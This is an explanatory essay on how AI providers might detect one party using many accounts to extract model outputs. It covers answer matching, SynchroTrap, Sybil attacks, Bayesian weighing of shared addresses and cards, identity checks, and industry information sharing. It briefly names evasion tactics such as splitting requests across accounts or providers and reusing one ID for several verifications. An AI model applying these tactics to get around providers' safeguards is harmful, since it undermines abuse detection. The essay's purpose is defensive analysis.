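Unlike the other signals, copied answers show information moving from one account to another. If an account receives a long piece of unusual code at 9:00 and another account pastes it into a prompt at 9:20, the second user probably got it from the first, directly or indirectly. Short passages are much weaker evidence because a model often gives similar answers to similar questions. Even a long match may come from two programmers working on the same project. This signal also can't detect anyone who combines the answers outside the service.

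To search for copied answers, a service has to record what every customer received and compare it with what everyone else sends. It could store hashes of passages instead of the text, but the matches would still reveal which customers exchange material.

All six signals could correctly indicate separate users even though one party collects the answers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations with AI models as a method that is still hard to stop. The people who had those conversations may have had their own reasons for each request and may never have dealt with one another.

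### Accounts that act together

The best published error rates for finding coordinated accounts come from social networks. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook and Instagram used to find accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time.

SynchroTrap counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a Facebook page or an IP address, and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It divides the number of matches between two accounts by the total number of actions they took, counting each matched pair once. If one account liked ten pages, another liked eight, and six of the likes match, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. The system links accounts that are similar enough over a period such as a week, and groups the linked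 accounts.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team checked random samples by hand and confirmed that 99.0% of the accounts caught for page likes were malicious, as were 99.7% of those caught for Instagram follows and 100% of those caught for logins, photo uploads and app installations. Facebook's other methods had caught only about 12% of the two million accounts that month, although two of the five activities had no dedicated defence before SynchroTrap.

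Even at 99.0% precision, about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts caught for page likes would be innocent. These figures don't show how many coordinated accounts SynchroTrap missed. The security team kept only clusters of more than 200 accounts, because almost all accounts in clusters that large were malicious. A request split across four accounts would fall far below that minimum.

The checks tested whether each account was malicious, not whether the accounts in a cluster had the same controller. Two spammers hired to promote one page by the same deadline could have ended up in the same cluster. Cao and colleagues give good reasons to expect coordination. Attackers have a limited number of machines, and their customers want a certain number of likes by a certain date. The second reason doesn't apply to someone who wants a few answers from an AI model, because they have no such customers.

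Many of the accounts also had innocent owners. Attackers had created 28.6% of the reviewed accounts that installed malicious apps and had taken over 64.3% from real users through malware or trickery. The sample may have been as small as 14 accounts, since every percentage in this breakdown matches a whole number of accounts out of 14. But if hijacking was anywhere near this common, banning every account in a cluster would have punished many victims.

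Automated accounts are also easier to detect than accounts that people run by hand. *TrollMagnifier* (2021), a study of state-sponsored accounts on social networks, notes that people usually operate these accounts manually, which makes them harder to detect than spam or fraud accounts. SynchroTrap's precision is therefore weak evidence of how well timing would identify a few people typing prompts.

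### Why cheap identities are hard to tell apart

Douceur's 2002 paper uses the term "Sybil attack" for one party posing as several. Without a central authority, computers that know one another only through messages have two ways to guard against this, and neither is reliable.

A computer can test newcomers directly by requiring each to do something that takes substantial resources, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the honest member with the least computing power. An attacker with 50 times that much power can solve 50 puzzles at once and pass as 50 members. If the tests happen at different times, even a weak attacker can pass an unlimited number by reusing the same machine.

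Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this. If the network accepts anyone with three vouchers, an attacker that gets three false identities through the direct test can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a weak attacker can gain several identities if honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can use a different name with each group of three members.

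The same limits apply to accounts if a service relies only on their cost. The fee has to be low enough for students to afford, but if it is $20, an attacker with $2,000 can open 100 accounts. Raising the fee until attackers give up would first drive away honest people with less money.

An AI company that acts as the authority for its own accounts must still ensure that each person gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for doing this. Many systems also depend implicitly on outside authorities. Douceur warned that a system that uses IP addresses as identities depends on whoever allocates them, so a change in how they are allocated can undermine the system's security. CGNAT is such a change, although it makes many people look like one person rather than making one person look like many.

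### Combining an address and a card

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a link should change an investigator's estimate. It multiplies the odds that two accounts have one controller by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (share of one-controller pairs with the link) / (share of separate-controller pairs with the link).

Suppose a service examines pairs of accounts that asked for related help, and one in 1,000 pairs has a single controller. The starting odds that a pair has a single controller are 1 to 999. Suppose also that half of the single-controller pairs share an address, compared with one in 10,000 pairs with separate controllers on home connections. A shared address then multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000, to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

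Now suppose that both accounts use a mobile carrier that gives many customers the same address, so one in 50 pairs of accounts with different controllers shares an address. A shared address then multiplies the odds that one person controls both accounts by only 25, which gives a probability of 2.4%.

The service then discovers that the two accounts also share a payment card. Among pairs of accounts with a common address, 40% of those with a single controller share a card. If only one in 10,000 of those with separate controllers does, the shared card multiplies the odds that the accounts have a single controller by 4,000. But if the accounts come from a group in which employers often pay for their staff, one in five pairs with separate controllers might share a card, and the match would only double the odds.

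| Separate-controller pairs that share an address | Probability of one controller after a shared address | After a shared card that is rare among separate users | After a shared card that is common among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | More than 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.4% | 99% | 4.8% |

The rates of card sharing must come from pairs of accounts that already share an IP address. Two random customers almost never use the same card, but two colleagues may share both an office connection and a company card. An investigator who treated the shared address and shared card as independent evidence could become 99% sure that the colleagues were one person, when the correct probability was 4.8%.

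The starting odds matter too. If only one pair of accounts in a million has the same controller, sharing a home address raises the probability to 0.5%, and also sharing a rare card raises it to 95%. If the shared address is the mobile carrier's instead, the same card raises it to only 9%.

These rates are invented, but a service could estimate the real ones. If it lets each person verify only one account, nearly every pair of verified accounts should have different owners. The fraction of those pairs that share an address shows how often the link occurs innocently. Verified customers may differ from the rest, so the service would need to compare people in the same country and on the same kind of connection.

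Small error rates also produce many mistakes when a service compares every account with every other. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one in 10,000 pairs of accounts run by different people shares an address, there are about 50 million false links, and a method that joins accounts on any single link could group huge numbers of strangers together.

### What identity checks require

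According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require verification for certain models or features. An identity check requires a physical government ID from a supported country and may also require a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. In April 2025, Singh reported a looser rule under which one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days. Under that rule, one person could have verified about four organisations a year, much as Douceur's attacker reuses one machine for several tests.

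The stricter rule can also catch honest people with good reasons for having two accounts. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum titled *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer who had verified a personal account said they couldn't verify a business account. OpenAI says its staff can't override results manually. But customers who fail the check keep the access they already have, so a mistaken failure is less damaging than a mistaken ban.

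OpenAI gives users more capability if they pass stronger verification. Biometric Update reports that individuals who want OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity work must pass a government ID check and provide other signals, such as the state of their device. Members who don't meet a newer requirement for hardware-backed passkeys, which let them sign in with a physical device, return to standard access. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three levels of access, and the most permissive required the strongest verification.

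An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's identity verification policy applied to a small number of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a wider use, in which customers may face a check when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine "platform integrity checks".

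The main objections concern the data. The Next Web notes that the facial geometry templates may count as biometric information under US state privacy laws. SC Media reports criticism of Persona, the company that runs the checks, over how long it keeps data and over its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic replies that it collects the minimum needed, doesn't train models on the data and doesn't share it for marketing. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. These promises limit how the companies use the data, but it could still be stolen, and customers can't change their faces the way they can replace a stolen card.

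An identity check makes it more expensive to open many accounts, but someone other than the person who passed the check may type the prompts, and a reseller's customers may never have to pass it.

### What providers share with one another

An attacker can also ask different companies for different pieces of a task, so that no single company's records would contain them all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023, runs an agreement for sharing information about threats. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the agreement is limited to member companies and gives possible attackers, methods of attack and technical indicators as examples of threat information. The forum's later *Progress Update* says members have shared collections of jailbreaks and information about security weaknesses. Neither document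 lists customers' payment or identity records among its examples.

Companies have been more cautious about acting together against model copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect copying. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been careful even about discussing detection and had not discussed countermeasures, because they feared breaking antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes this testimony, adds that SpaceXAI and smaller companies aren't members.

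A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that share information about certain serious AI risks, including copying by Chinese companies that threatens national security. The companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Just Security's article, whose authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors, supports the bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported a separate route through Congress in September. The Trump administration has criticised a broader exemption that would also let companies coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

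The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashed prompts would help companies spot repetitive copying campaigns, but not split requests. Hashing also gives account details only limited protection, because a company can hash its own customers' email addresses and look for matches.

Sharing tips between companies can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly links a customer to an attacker and a second company acts on the tip, the first may treat the second's action as confirmation. Both decisions would rest on the same evidence, which should be counted only once under Bayes' rule.

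### Matching the response to the evidence

A service doesn't need the same confidence for every response. If acting against an innocent customer does harm *c* and acting against an attacker brings benefit *b*, the service should act when the probability that the customer is an attacker is above *c* / (*b* + *c*). If an unnecessary review does a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold for review is about 9%. The threshold for a ban is 90% if a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a justified one does good.

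| Response | Harm to an honest customer if the link is wrong |
|---|---|
| Closer review | A person or another model reads private conversations |
| Rate limit | Work slows down, for everyone behind the address if the limit applies to an address |
| Refusing one request | The customer loses one answer, which may matter a great deal to a security engineer |
| Identity check | The customer must hand over personal data and may not have an accepted ID |
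| Banning the whole cluster | Every innocent member loses an account and any work that depends on it |

These thresholds apply to the probability that an attacker controls both accounts. That is lower than the probability that one person controls both, because many people have two accounts for harmless reasons. In the home connection example, a shared address makes it 83% likely that one person controls both accounts. If half of such people are attackers, the probability of an attacker is about 42%, which is enough for a review but far from enough for a ban. The mobile carrier's address alone doesn't justify even a review.

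Banning a whole cluster can harm many innocent people at once. If each of 100 accounts has a 5% chance of being in the cluster by mistake, a ban hits five innocent people on average. The mistakes may also be correlated, as when the accounts in a supposed campaign belong to students in the same university course. A burst of appeals from one institution would then be a strong sign that the service had mistaken a shared network for a shared owner.

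Facebook responded to SynchroTrap's findings in smaller steps. It tested whether a human was using each suspected account, cancelled the coordinated actions and sent posts and photos for inspection. To protect people whose accounts attackers had hijacked, it cancelled only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster. Despite the tests, SynchroTrap caught 5–15% of the accounts a second time. Cao and colleagues couldn't tell whether attackers had passed the tests or the real owners had passed them and then lost control again.
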